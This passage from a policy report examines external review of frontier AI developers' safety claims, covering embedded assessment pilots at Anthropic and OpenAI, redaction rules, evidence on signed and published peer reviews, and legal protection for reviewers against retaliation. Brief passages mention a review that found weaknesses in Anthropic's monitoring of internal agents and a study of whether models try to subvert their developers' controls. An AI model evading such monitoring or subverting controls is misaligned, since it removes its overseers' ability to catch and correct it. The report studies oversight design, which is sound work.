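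Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR publicly confirmed this. The marks show readers which step of the argument has a gap, so they can treat the rest as complete instead of wondering whether any given sentence has lost an important qualification. But a developer could mark some cuts and hide others without outsiders being able to tell, so someone who has compared the full and redacted versions has to confirm that every cut is marked. This is a narrow factual question, so readers can trust the answer more easily than a judgement about risk.

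METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication but made no changes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that METR's conclusions did not depend on any redacted information except where the report notes it. Every published review should include such a statement.

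### Two short pilots inside developers

Embedded assessment is new in AI but common elsewhere. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and a permanent team at each of the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two attempts at embedded assessment in frontier AI companies.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is good evidence that embedded reviewers can find problems outsiders would miss.

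The other pilot followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six in total, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits to fill gaps in earlier drafts of their report. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and request fuller records, but they could not question the model involved or examine infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

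Both pilots were too narrow to support a conclusion about a whole company. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping reviewers at developers continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months, because developers' internal systems change quickly. Reviewers would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. Long stays could make reviewers too friendly with their hosts, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically check their findings.

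### What developers have done since September

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

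Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. By October it had given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, though it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a cut justified. By contrast, Anthropic had the right to block METR's review of the August 2026 risk report, as Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed. METR takes no payment for its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

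OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out pilots with the four evaluators that the company signed up in November:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful actions.
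- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but also thinks the pilots fall short of the promise. OpenAI's wording supports both criticisms, since it offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Still, the pilots include access to training records and unfinished versions of models, which outsiders have rarely seen.

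Under its terms, Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Staff interviews are most valuable when they contradict the company, but Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish any contradiction it can't establish independently. It may at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

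Gyges argued in September that METR had too few staff to check Anthropic and no authority that the company couldn't revoke. Six people are still a small team for such a large task. Because the agreement is voluntary, they also lack the legal power of the examiners who work inside big banks, to whom Anthropic compares them.

### Protecting secrets without weakening the review

Developers have good reason to worry about what outsiders might learn. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. An embedded reviewer might overhear an unrelated conversation or learn how engineers solve a problem, and then take a job with a competitor. Working on site can still be safer than remote access, which may require the developer to send sensitive credentials over the internet.

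Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. Developers can give reviewers company laptops, limit their access to the systems they need, log their activity and check their notes before they leave. 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluators must view sensitive material in its offices on company devices. In American patent cases, experts read a rival's source code on a secured computer and may not take copies away. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and AI reviewers could accept a similar delay before joining a competitor of the developer they reviewed.

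Software may eventually allow some tests that keep both the developer's model and the reviewer's test questions private. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Security measures can also give the developer too much control. If the team under review can watch the reviewers' tests, it can prepare for the next round. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can't observe. If the developer must keep logs, its security staff could hold them and share them with the team under review only after a suspected breach.

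Legal risk is harder to remove. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand a safety reviewer's notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers warn the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court for confidential treatment. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would suppress the reviews the public most needs to see, so a designer should leave it out.

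Developers will still refuse some requests, occasionally for good reasons. Reviewers should publish a list of what they asked for and didn't get, describing secret items only in general terms. If a developer doesn't adequately justify a refusal, Brundage and colleagues would also have reviewers draw an unfavourable conclusion from it, as financial auditors do.

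## Whether to name reviewers and publish their reports

Naming reviewers lets readers look for conflicts of interest, but either naming them or publishing their reports could make them less willing to write what they think of the evidence. Journals have tried the two steps separately and together. *The present and future of peer review* notes that *F1000Research* requires reviewers to sign their reports, while most journals let them choose. Some journals publish the reports during the review, and others publish them only for accepted papers.

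### Three trials of signed reviews

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes a 1998 *BMJ* trial in which two reviewers read each paper. The researchers randomly chose one reviewer from each pair and asked that reviewer for permission to reveal their name to the paper's authors. The other reviewer stayed anonymous.

Two editors, who didn't know which reviewers had agreed to be named, then scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven points. Five covered how well the review discussed the paper's research question, originality, methods, presentation and interpretation of results, and the other two covered how constructive its comments were and how well it backed them up. The quality score was the average of the seven, and the researchers considered a difference of 0.4 large enough to matter to an editor.

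A psychiatry journal published a similar trial in 2000. It asked 322 reviewers whether they would let authors see their names, and 245 agreed. Whenever one of those 245 reviewed a paper over the next 18 months, the journal decided at random whether to tell the authors the reviewer's name.

*Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) tested publishing reviewers' reports on the web at the *BMJ*. The journal already showed reviewers' names to authors, so every reviewer in the trial signed. About half learned, after agreeing to take part, that their signed report might also appear on the journal's website.

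| | *BMJ*, 1999 | Psychiatry journal, 2000 | *BMJ*, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Named to authors v anonymous | Named to authors v anonymous | Signed and possibly online v signed for authors only |
| Reviews | 226 | 358 | 471 |
| Quality out of 5 | 3.09 v 3.06 | 3.35 v 3.14 | No significant difference (0.04) |
| Recommendation | Publish: 56% v 47% | Reject: 18% v 33% | Accept: 62% v 57% |
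| Time spent | About the same | 2.05 v 1.65 hours | 3.0 v 2.6 hours |
| Refusals | 35% v 23% | 24% refused or didn't reply, before the trial | 55%, before reviewers knew their group |

Only the psychiatry trial found a clear gain in quality, but a true gain of about 0.1 points would fit both trials. The 1999 data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.12 points to a gain of 0.19, and the psychiatry data with a gain of 0.03 to 0.39. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled trials that revealed reviewers' names to authors or to one another, and found an average gain of roughly 0.1 points. That is about a quarter of the smallest gain the *BMJ* researchers thought would matter.

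Recruitment may explain some of the remaining difference between the trials. Everyone in the psychiatry trial had agreed in advance to sign. At the *BMJ* in 1999, more people dropped out of the named group than the anonymous one, so the groups may have differed in ways other than signing. Reviewers at a specialist journal are also more likely to know the authors, which could make signing feel more serious. In the 2010 trial, both groups signed, so a smaller difference between them is unsurprising.

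Signed reviews at the psychiatry journal were also more courteous, scoring 4.51 out of 5 for tone against 4.27 for unsigned reviews, though both scores are near the polite end of the scale. These findings don't show that reviewers find more faults when they are named. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, naming reviewers made no detectable difference to how many planted weaknesses they noticed.

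Naming had a larger effect on verdicts. Bruce and colleagues estimated that it cut the odds of a recommendation to reject by 44%, although the trials varied a good deal. If a third of anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting a paper, about 22% of named reviewers would. The trials did not check whose verdicts were right, so named reviewers may have held back or anonymous ones may have been too harsh. For AI safety claims, a designer should treat the shift as a drawback, because a mistaken approval may harm the public, while a developer can answer an unnecessary objection.

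In the 1999 trial, authors also scored the reviews before they knew whether their papers would be accepted. They gave an average of 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection and 3.20 to the rest, while editors rated the two groups almost equally. A developer's satisfaction with a review is likewise poor evidence that the review was good, so it shouldn't influence whether the reviewer gets more work.

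### When a refusal matters

In the 1999 trial, 44 of the 125 people first invited to sign declined, compared with 29 of the 125 whom the journal offered anonymity. The difference of 12 percentage points is only just statistically significant, and two earlier trials had found no significant effect on refusals. The 55% refusal rate in the 2010 trial doesn't show whether openness deters reviewers, because people declined before they knew which group they would join. van Rooyen and colleagues also point out that more people say they would refuse to review under such a policy than actually refuse once a journal adopts it.

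When a reviewer declines, a general medical journal can usually invite somebody else, but an organiser of AI reviews may know of only two virologists with the right skills and no ties to the developer. If each declines independently at the *BMJ* rates, the chance that both decline rises from 5% if reviewers are anonymous to 12% if they are named. Signing can also take up more of a reviewer's time, leaving the few qualified people less available for other reviews.

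The psychiatry journal may have lost little review quality when people refused to sign. It collected 57 reviews from people who had declined to join the trial, and these averaged 2.78 for quality, below both groups in the trial. But assuming that AI experts who refuse are also weaker reviewers would be risky. Someone who relies on developers for access or hopes to work for one has more reason to refuse, and may also know the systems unusually well.

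### Publishing the text without the names

A better test of open reports comes from a pilot at five Elsevier journals, which published reviews between 2012 and 2017. Anyone who agreed to review had their report published if the journal accepted the paper, but could choose whether to sign it. Researchers compared reviewers' behaviour before and during the pilot across 9,220 submissions and 18,525 completed reviews.

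Publishing reports in the pilot had no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or speed, once the researchers allowed for trends over time. The share of invited reviewers who agreed fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but a similar decline occurred at five comparable journals that didn't publish reviews. The tone of the reports barely changed. Journals weren't randomly assigned to the pilot, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's, but the comparison journals make it fairly persuasive.

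Only 8.1% of the reviewers in the pilot agreed to publish their names, so most were willing to share their reports with the public only anonymously. If the journals had required reviewers to publish both their reports and their names, many more might have refused.

*Nature* has since moved in the same direction. In 2021, nearly half of its authors agreed to publish anonymous reports on their papers (Nature, 2022). Since June 2025, the journal has published the reports for all newly submitted research papers that it accepts, while letting reviewers stay anonymous. This removes a source of bias in the public record, since authors can no longer withhold embarrassing reviews.

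Some recent evidence links open reports to better work. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) compared reviews from two leading AI conferences. Reviews from ICLR, which publishes them for every submission, tended to be more correct and complete than those from NeurIPS, which mostly publishes them for accepted papers. The conferences also differ in their reviewers and submissions, so openness may not be the cause. Nature's *Papers with open peer-review reports are less likely to be retracted* (2026) describes another association, but the researchers it cites want more evidence. That association may arise because, where authors can choose, confident authors are more willing to publish the reviews.

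### When reviewers choose whether to sign

Many journals let reviewers decide whether to sign, but favourable reviews are more likely to be signed. van Sambeek and Lakens (2021), in *Reviewers’ Decision to Sign Reviews is Related to Their Recommendation*, analysed about 4,200 first-round reviews from two Royal Society journals, 37% of which were signed. Of the signed reviews, 27% recommended major revisions or rejection, compared with 47% of the unsigned ones. About 12,000 reviews at another publisher, PeerJ, showed a similar pattern, as did the Elsevier pilot.

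Reviewers may sign only when their review is positive, or generous reviewers may be more willing to sign every review. Van Sambeek and Lakens couldn't tell these explanations apart because they couldn't identify who wrote the unsigned reviews. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* also reports that reviewers who disclosed their names gave higher scores, in this case for a paper's likely impact.

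*Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (Sahakyan and AlShebli, 2025), a much larger study, is more reassuring about whether signed reviews are less critical. It used a language model to classify sentences in about 80,000 reviews. Reviewers had signed 6% of those at *Nature Communications* and 25% of those at *PLOS ONE*. The signed reviews contained more praise, more constructive suggestions and more questions, but not significantly less criticism. However, all of the papers had been accepted, so the sample left out rejected papers, where a reviewer's objections were most likely to have been decisive.

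If reviewers could decide whether to sign after reaching a verdict, names would appear mainly on favourable reports. Developers could also infer that a reviewer who didn't sign was hostile. Reviewers should therefore decide when they accept the appointment, before they see any confidential evidence, and the organiser should hold them to that decision unless their safety is threatened.

### Doubts that reviewers keep to themselves

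Candour is harder to study than quality or tone. A review can score well on the *BMJ* scale by making polite, well-supported comments about the methods while leaving out the reviewer's most serious doubt. The scale also doesn't measure whether the comments are correct, as van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge. A blunt review might be more candid but lose marks for offering no constructive suggestions.

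One way to look for missing doubts is to compare what reviewers tell authors with what they tell editors in private. *Transparency in peer review* (O'Brien, Artino and colleagues, 2021) compared these comments in 358 reviews at a medical education journal whose reviewers were anonymous to authors. It focused on 86 reviews that recommended rejection. In 17 of these, the reviewer told the editor something the authors didn't see, and in 7 the private comments were harsher in tone. One reviewer told the editor that a manuscript was unsuitable for publication but suggested to the authors how to fix its problems.

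These figures make reviewers look a little more open than they were, because the researchers counted a review with no private comments as consistent. Only 48 of the 86 reviews included private comments, so about a third of the reviewers who wrote privately to the editor added something. Some of those additions had nothing to do with the manuscript, such as questions about the rating system. Even so, anonymity doesn't seem to remove the urge to soften a verdict. The study also couldn't detect doubts that reviewers kept from both authors and editors.

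Direct evidence on whether named reviewers hold back more is thin and mixed. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of earlier research, describes a study that found no appreciable difference in hedging (words that express uncertainty) between journals where signing was optional and those where it was compulsory. It also describes a survey of 12 reviewers and six authors in software engineering. Most said that when named they were more likely to write "bland and cautious" reviews that kept to technical points. If reviewers of AI safety claims did the same, they might list faults in a test's scoring but not say that the developer's conclusion was wrong.

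Refusals could hide more criticism than cautious wording does. Suppose an organiser invites 100 experts, 30 of whom doubt a developer's claim. If 23 decline for reasons unrelated to their opinion, doubters make up 30% of the 77 who remain. Suppose naming then drives away another 12, as the *BMJ* figures suggest, and all 12 are doubters who fear the consequences. That leaves about 11 doubters among 65 reviewers, or 17%. Even if all 65 wrote honest and thorough reports, the public would get a misleading picture of expert opinion.

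That is an extreme case, but an organiser can check for it. It should publish how many people it invited and how many declined, and confidentially ask those who declined whether naming was the reason. At the end of a review, it should also ask each reviewer privately whether the report leaves out any doubt they have about the claim. If a doubt could change the verdict, the organiser should work out with the reviewer how to include it, without attribution if necessary.

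The psychiatry trial asked reviewers to put all their comments in the report and send none privately to the editor. This prevents a journal from rejecting a paper for reasons its authors never see. But without a private channel, a reviewer who is nervous about raising a doubt in public may not raise it at all, so AI reviews should keep a private channel.

### Hiding reviewers from one another

Reviewers on a team may also hold back in front of colleagues. Rastogi, Song and colleagues tested this in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024), at a 2022 AI conference where reviewers discussed papers on an online forum. They randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions in which reviewers either could or couldn't see one another's names. The papers' authors did not know the reviewers' names in either case.

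Senior reviewers had more influence when names were visible. Among papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's initial score 50% of the time when names were visible and 40% when they weren't. Reviewers posted slightly more comments when anonymous (0.53 per paper, against 0.46). Surprisingly, nearly all of the extra comments came from senior reviewers. Politeness did not differ.

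Reviewers were asked what should decide the policy on naming reviewers, and they ranked feeling safe to express an opinion highest and politeness lowest. Yet those in named discussions reported feeling no less comfortable about speaking up than those in anonymous ones. About 7% of those who answered another question said they had encountered dishonest behaviour made possible by visible names, such as pressure to accept a paper.

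Members of a team that works together for weeks on a safety case can't stay anonymous to one another. But they could send their first lists of flaws to the organiser, who would circulate them without names before the team meets. The team would then consider a statistician's objection before anyone knew that a famous AI researcher disagreed with it.

### Naming reviewers of AI safety claims

An AI review could name the reviewing organisation but not the staff who worked on the review, name the individual reviewers, or keep them anonymous while a trusted body vouches for them.

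Naming only the organisation lets readers check who funds it, which developers it works with and how it has judged earlier models, but not whether the person who ran the tests used to work for the developer or is applying for a job there. Leaving out individual names protects staff from public abuse but does little to hide them from the developer, whose employees have probably met them. It can also conceal disagreement, because an organisation that wants to keep its access may tone down a junior employee's objection before publication. The organisation should therefore say how it checked for personal conflicts of interest and let staff add an unsigned dissent.

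Naming individual reviewers tells readers the most about who did the review. METR's August review of Anthropic's risk report listed three reviewers by name, so anyone could look up their careers and past opinions. Naming reviewers also gives them credit for good work, which may attract some people, though being named may deter others. Reviewers still have to declare shareholdings and private job talks, which a name doesn't reveal. The journal trials suggest that signing reviews won't make them noticeably worse, but may make verdicts milder and lead more people to decline to review. Both effects could be stronger in AI, where reviewers depend on so few companies.

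The third arrangement resembles ordinary peer review, in which the editor knows who the reviewers are and readers trust the editor. For AI, the body that appoints the team could check each reviewer's finances and employment, then publish a summary such as "two of the five have received research funding from the developer". Readers would depend on that body's honesty and couldn't spot a conflict that it had missed or thought unimportant. Reviewers would have the most freedom to be frank, but only if the developer can't identify them. A virologist with experience of breaking AI safeguards may be recognisable from that description alone.

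None of these arrangements hides the developer from its reviewers. *Who Pays for Open Review* (2026) models how reviewers' scores may shift when they can see an author's reputation:

shift in score = γ × (author's reputation − average reputation),

where γ is how strongly reviewers defer to reputation. Well-regarded authors gain and lesser-known ones lose, and the shift changes the most decisions where many papers sit close to the line. A respected AI developer could get a similar benefit of the doubt on a borderline claim, even from an anonymous reviewer. A pass mark agreed before the results are known leaves less room for this than an open-ended judgement that the overall risk is "low".

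Whether to name reviewers depends mainly on whether the developer will learn their names anyway. It will if they interview its staff or work in its offices, so anonymity would withhold useful information from the public while giving the reviewers little protection from the developer. In these cases, the lead reviewers should be named, except anyone who faces harassment. If a review relies only on documents, the appointing body can relay questions and answers and keep the names from both the developer and the public. Those reviewers should be able to choose anonymity, and the appointing body should publish their reports either way.

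## Protecting reviewers from retaliation

Anonymity protects only reviewers whom the developer can't identify, so the others need another kind of protection. Designers have to choose that protection without good data on the risk of retaliation, because researchers have often asked reviewers whether they fear it but have rarely measured how often it happens.

### What reviewers fear

*Survey on open peer review* (Ross-Hellauer et al., 2017) collected 3,062 responses from authors, reviewers and editors. About 65% thought reviewers would be less likely to criticise a paper strongly if its authors knew their names, and 67% thought fewer people would agree to review. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result, because most respondents had some experience of open review, and the sample probably leaned towards supporters of open science. But respondents were predicting how reviewers in general would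 behave rather than reporting their own experiences.

AI researchers have similar worries even when reviews are unsigned. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, about 35% feared somebody could identify them if a conference published their anonymous reviews. Senior researchers were as fearful as junior ones. Most reviewers said publication didn't change how critical they were, while 12% said they became harsher and 6% milder. But among the most fearful, 26% said they became milder and 17% harsher.

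Security research is closer to AI safety review, because the critic examines the product of a company that can afford lawyers. *Under Pressure* (Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 112 security researchers and journalists, about half of whom had received a legal threat. Of those threatened, only 8% reported a lawsuit, and 63% neither retracted nor changed their work. Yet 44% of all respondents said fear of threats had affected what they did. One researcher who had received legal demands wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now."

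The true rates could be lower, because the respondents volunteered and people who have received threats may be more likely to answer such a survey. Even so, a count of lawsuits would miss most of the effect.

### Why retaliation is hard to count

Ross-Hellauer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the extent of retribution against reviewers was unknown. *Guidelines for open peer review implementation* (Ross-Hellauer and Görögh, 2019) still had only anecdotal evidence. A journal editorial, *Just the Facts* (2018), mentions biologists who described on Twitter how authors had retaliated against them. Such accounts show that retaliation happens, but not how often critical reviews lead to it.

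Much retaliation leaves no trace, and counts of it also miss people who may have stayed silent out of fear. *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* analysed answers from 194 academics at eight European universities. Professors had reported 67% of the cases of misconduct they described, but doctoral students had reported only 39%, and junior researchers often said they had feared for their careers. The sample was small and self-selected, and accusing a colleague of misconduct is riskier than reviewing a paper.

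Retaliation is even harder to detect in AI because so few evaluators are involved. Suppose a developer ordinarily drops a fifth of its outside evaluators each year, and this year it drops two of the five who criticised it. If it treated critics like everyone else, it would still drop at least two of them about 26% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴), so nobody could infer retaliation from one such year. An independent body should therefore record every evaluator a developer appoints, renews or drops, so that people can look for patterns across several years and several developers.

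### The OpenReview leak

In November 2025, a software fault in OpenReview, a website that runs peer review for many AI conferences, exposed the names of thousands of reviewers. It also exposed the names of authors and area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions. According to ICLR, one of the conferences affected, OpenReview fixed the fault about an hour after ICLR learned of it on November 27. By then someone had copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, about 45% of the conference's papers. The next day the organisers found that a commenter had publicly identified reviewers on 600 papers.

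The organisers found that outsiders were harassing and intimidating reviewers and offering them bribes. They also learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. They froze the discussions and assigned new area chairs, whose names the leak had not revealed. They also restored every review and score to its state before the discussion period, because people might have been exploiting the fault since November 11. They identified and banned the person who had spread the names. In March, ICLR (2026) reported that many of the threats and collusion attempts had come from outside its research community. It had banned the offenders within the community and rejected their papers.

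ICLR didn't say how many reviewers received threats, so the rate of retaliation is unknown even in this well-documented case. The organisers could undo tainted scores because they had the earlier versions, and they could punish authors because authors wanted their papers accepted. They had much less power over outsiders, and a body that reviews AI safety claims would have just as little power over a developer.

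ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the leak's effect on its reviews as very minor, because reviewers had finalised nearly all of them beforehand. An organiser of AI reviews should store a dated copy of each reviewer's findings before the developer sees them, so that the organiser can ask why if a reviewer later drops a serious objection.

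### Two lawsuits against scientific critics

In *Sarkar v Doe* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2016), cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar alleged that in June 2014 the University of Mississippi withdrew its offer of a tenured job with a $350,000 salary, which he had already accepted. According to Sarkar, the university cited comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists can discuss published research anonymously. He sued the unknown commenters for defamation and other wrongs, and subpoenaed information that would identify them.

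PubPeer fought the subpoena. A trial judge ordered it to identify one commenter, but the appeal court ruled that it didn't have to reveal anything about any user, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. Before deciding whether to unmask anyone, the court considered whether Sarkar's claims were strong enough to proceed, and it held that an opinion about facts readers can see for themselves is not defamatory. The commenters stayed anonymous because PubPeer was willing to go to court and the judges examined the claims first.

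The bloggers at Data Colada, who were not anonymous, found evidence of fabricated data in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, and took it to Harvard before publishing. Harvard investigated for a year and a half and agreed with them. Gino, who denies the allegations, then sued the bloggers and Harvard for $25 million, as Data Colada recounts. To get the case dismissed early, the bloggers had to show that her claims would fail even if her factual allegations were true, so they couldn't begin by arguing that the evidence favoured them.

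In September 2024 the judge dismissed all the claims against the bloggers, according to The Harvard Crimson. The bloggers had based their conclusions on evidence they showed readers, which protected them from liability, but they still spent more than a year as defendants. Supporters gave over $378,000 towards their legal defence. The bloggers later asked the judge to penalise Gino and her former lawyers for bringing the case. Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025) reports that he refused because the bloggers had not proved that the suit met the high threshold for such a penalty.

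Harvard's part of the case lasted longer. The judge rejected Gino's eight remaining claims in November 2026 (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider his ruling on one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

In America, defendants usually win defamation cases over allegations of academic misconduct. They won eight of the nine cases in one selection. But one critic, David Sanders, waited almost four years for his victory over the cancer researcher Carlo Croce.

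Reviewers of AI safety claims may have weaker protection against defamation suits than other critics, because they often can't show readers their evidence. Courts can treat an opinion as a factual claim if it implies damaging facts that the speaker doesn't disclose. A reviewer who writes that a developer's monitoring is inadequate, for reasons too sensitive to publish, takes that risk. The review agreement should therefore let reviewers use confidential evidence to defend themselves in court, under seal if necessary.

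### What a developer can do to a reviewer

A developer has several ways to punish a reviewer, and most of them don't involve a court.

| Penalty | How it could happen | Most direct protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access | The developer withdraws the model or staff interviews partway through a review | A short list of permitted reasons, with an outside arbitrator |
| Suspending accounts | The developer treats safety tests as misuse | A technical safe harbour |
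| Enforcing a confidentiality agreement | The developer calls an unwelcome finding a trade secret | A narrow definition of secrets and a quick outside ruling |
| Withholding future work | The developer hires somebody else next time | Appointment and payment by an outside body |
| Suing or issuing a subpoena | The developer claims defamation or breach of contract, or demands private messages | A legal safe harbour and a defence fund |

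Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns what developers are allowed to do, not what they have done. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared developers' rules on publication. OpenAI required evaluators who tested a model before release under a confidentiality agreement to get approval before publishing their findings. Evaluators who tested the released model independently could publish without approval. xAI could review and possibly redact evaluators' findings, while the Chinese developer Z.ai said its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was released. A developer could use an approval rule to suppress criticism, but having such a rule is not evidence that it has done so.

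Withdrawn access is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but that alone doesn't show that the company was punishing the institute for an earlier finding.

The clearest recent dispute over legal pressure involved a campaign group rather than an appointed reviewer. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, alleged that OpenAI was using the case to intimidate its critics. OpenAI said it wanted to know about Encode's links to Musk, whose side Encode had supported in a court filing.

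None of these cases establishes that a frontier developer punished an appointed reviewer over a finding, but the quietest penalties would rarely become public.

### Safe harbours and secure access

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for conduct that meets stated conditions. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour to protect people who test AI systems in good faith from legal reprisal, and a technical one to protect them from account suspension. This resembles established practice in cybersecurity, where America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends that organisations treat good-faith research that follows their published policies as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it.

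It is unclear how widely AI developers have adopted the proposal. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues still described a legal safe harbour as an option for embedded assessments, not a settled practice. Their version would protect evaluators who test within the agreed scope and report findings through the agreed process. Evaluators who used unapproved methods could lose that protection. A contract like this would not protect outsiders who find a flaw on their own, so developers should also publish a safe harbour that anyone can rely on.

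Protecting reviewers' accounts from suspension takes practical arrangements as well as a promise. Someone testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks will send the same prompts as a criminal, so a developer could suspend their account by mistake. To prevent this, developers could register reviewers' accounts and require a person to check the context before suspending one. An outside body should decide appeals within days, because a reviewer may have only two weeks of access.

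A safe harbour doesn't guarantee continued access, so the agreement should run for a fixed period. The developer should be able to end it early only for specific reasons, such as a serious security breach or repeated testing outside the agreed scope, and never because of an unfavourable finding. If the developer suspects a breach, it could immediately block access to the affected system while an arbitrator decides whether the rest of the review may continue. The developer should also have to give its reasons in writing, and the reviewers could publish them after removing any secrets.

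Contracts can't easily force a developer to rehire a critic, which is another reason for an outside body to appoint and pay reviewers.

### Paying for a defence

A developer's promise not to sue doesn't protect reviewers from claims by others, such as a supplier whose product they criticise. The developer could reasonably promise to cover reviewers' legal costs or losses from third-party claims that arise from an authorised review (an indemnity). The developer would be a poor source of money for reviewers' disputes with the developer itself, so an independent fund should cover those, perhaps with a share of the compulsory fees that pay for reviews.

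The fund should help as soon as a threatening letter arrives. In the survey by Dissent Doe and Whittaker, some people retracted their work because they had no lawyer or because their employer didn't want a fight. Early advice might have shown some of them that the threat was weak. A useful model is the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Scientific Integrity Reporting Project*, which offers scientists confidential advice from its lawyers, protected by attorney-client privilege. Individual reviewers need their own access to legal help because an evaluation organisation may prefer to settle quietly and keep its relationship with the developer.

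### The limits of whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing or danger at work. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It covers reports to authorities and to some people inside the company. Outside reviewers are not the developer's employees, so this provision does not protect them.

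The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader, covering contractors as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of that Act. But the directive generally favours reports to the organisation or the authorities and protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. A published opinion that a safety case is weak may not be protected, because it may not reveal a breach.

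Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements for embedded assessments expressly preserve any whistleblowing rights that apply. This reassures reviewers that a confidentiality clause doesn't stop them from going to a regulator, but it creates no new rights. Legislators should extend protection to outside reviewers and their staff, and define retaliation to include lost access and cancelled contracts.

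### A body that holds the names

When reviewers are anonymous, the body that appoints them has to keep their names from the developer. PubPeer succeeded in protecting its users' anonymity, but other organisations may not try as hard. In an earlier Michigan case described in the Sarkar judgment, a law school subpoenaed a web-hosting company to identify an anonymous critic. An employee apparently revealed the critic's identity while the court was still considering the critic's objection.

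The body should promise to notify reviewers of any demand for their names and to contest it where the law allows. It should also store as little data as possible, keep names separate from reviews, and restrict access to a few staff. The OpenReview leak shows that a large database of names is dangerous even when nobody intends to misuse it.

Even good security can't keep every reviewer anonymous. *ECHO* (2026) presents a method for linking anonymous reviews to the reviewers' own submissions, using only material that peer review routinely makes public. An editor could reduce this risk by removing distinctive phrases and references to the reviewer's own work, with the reviewer's approval. In a small field, however, a reviewer's choice of criticisms may reveal who they are, so anonymous reviewers still need the safe harbour and the defence fund.

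### What the developer can do about leaks and falsehoods

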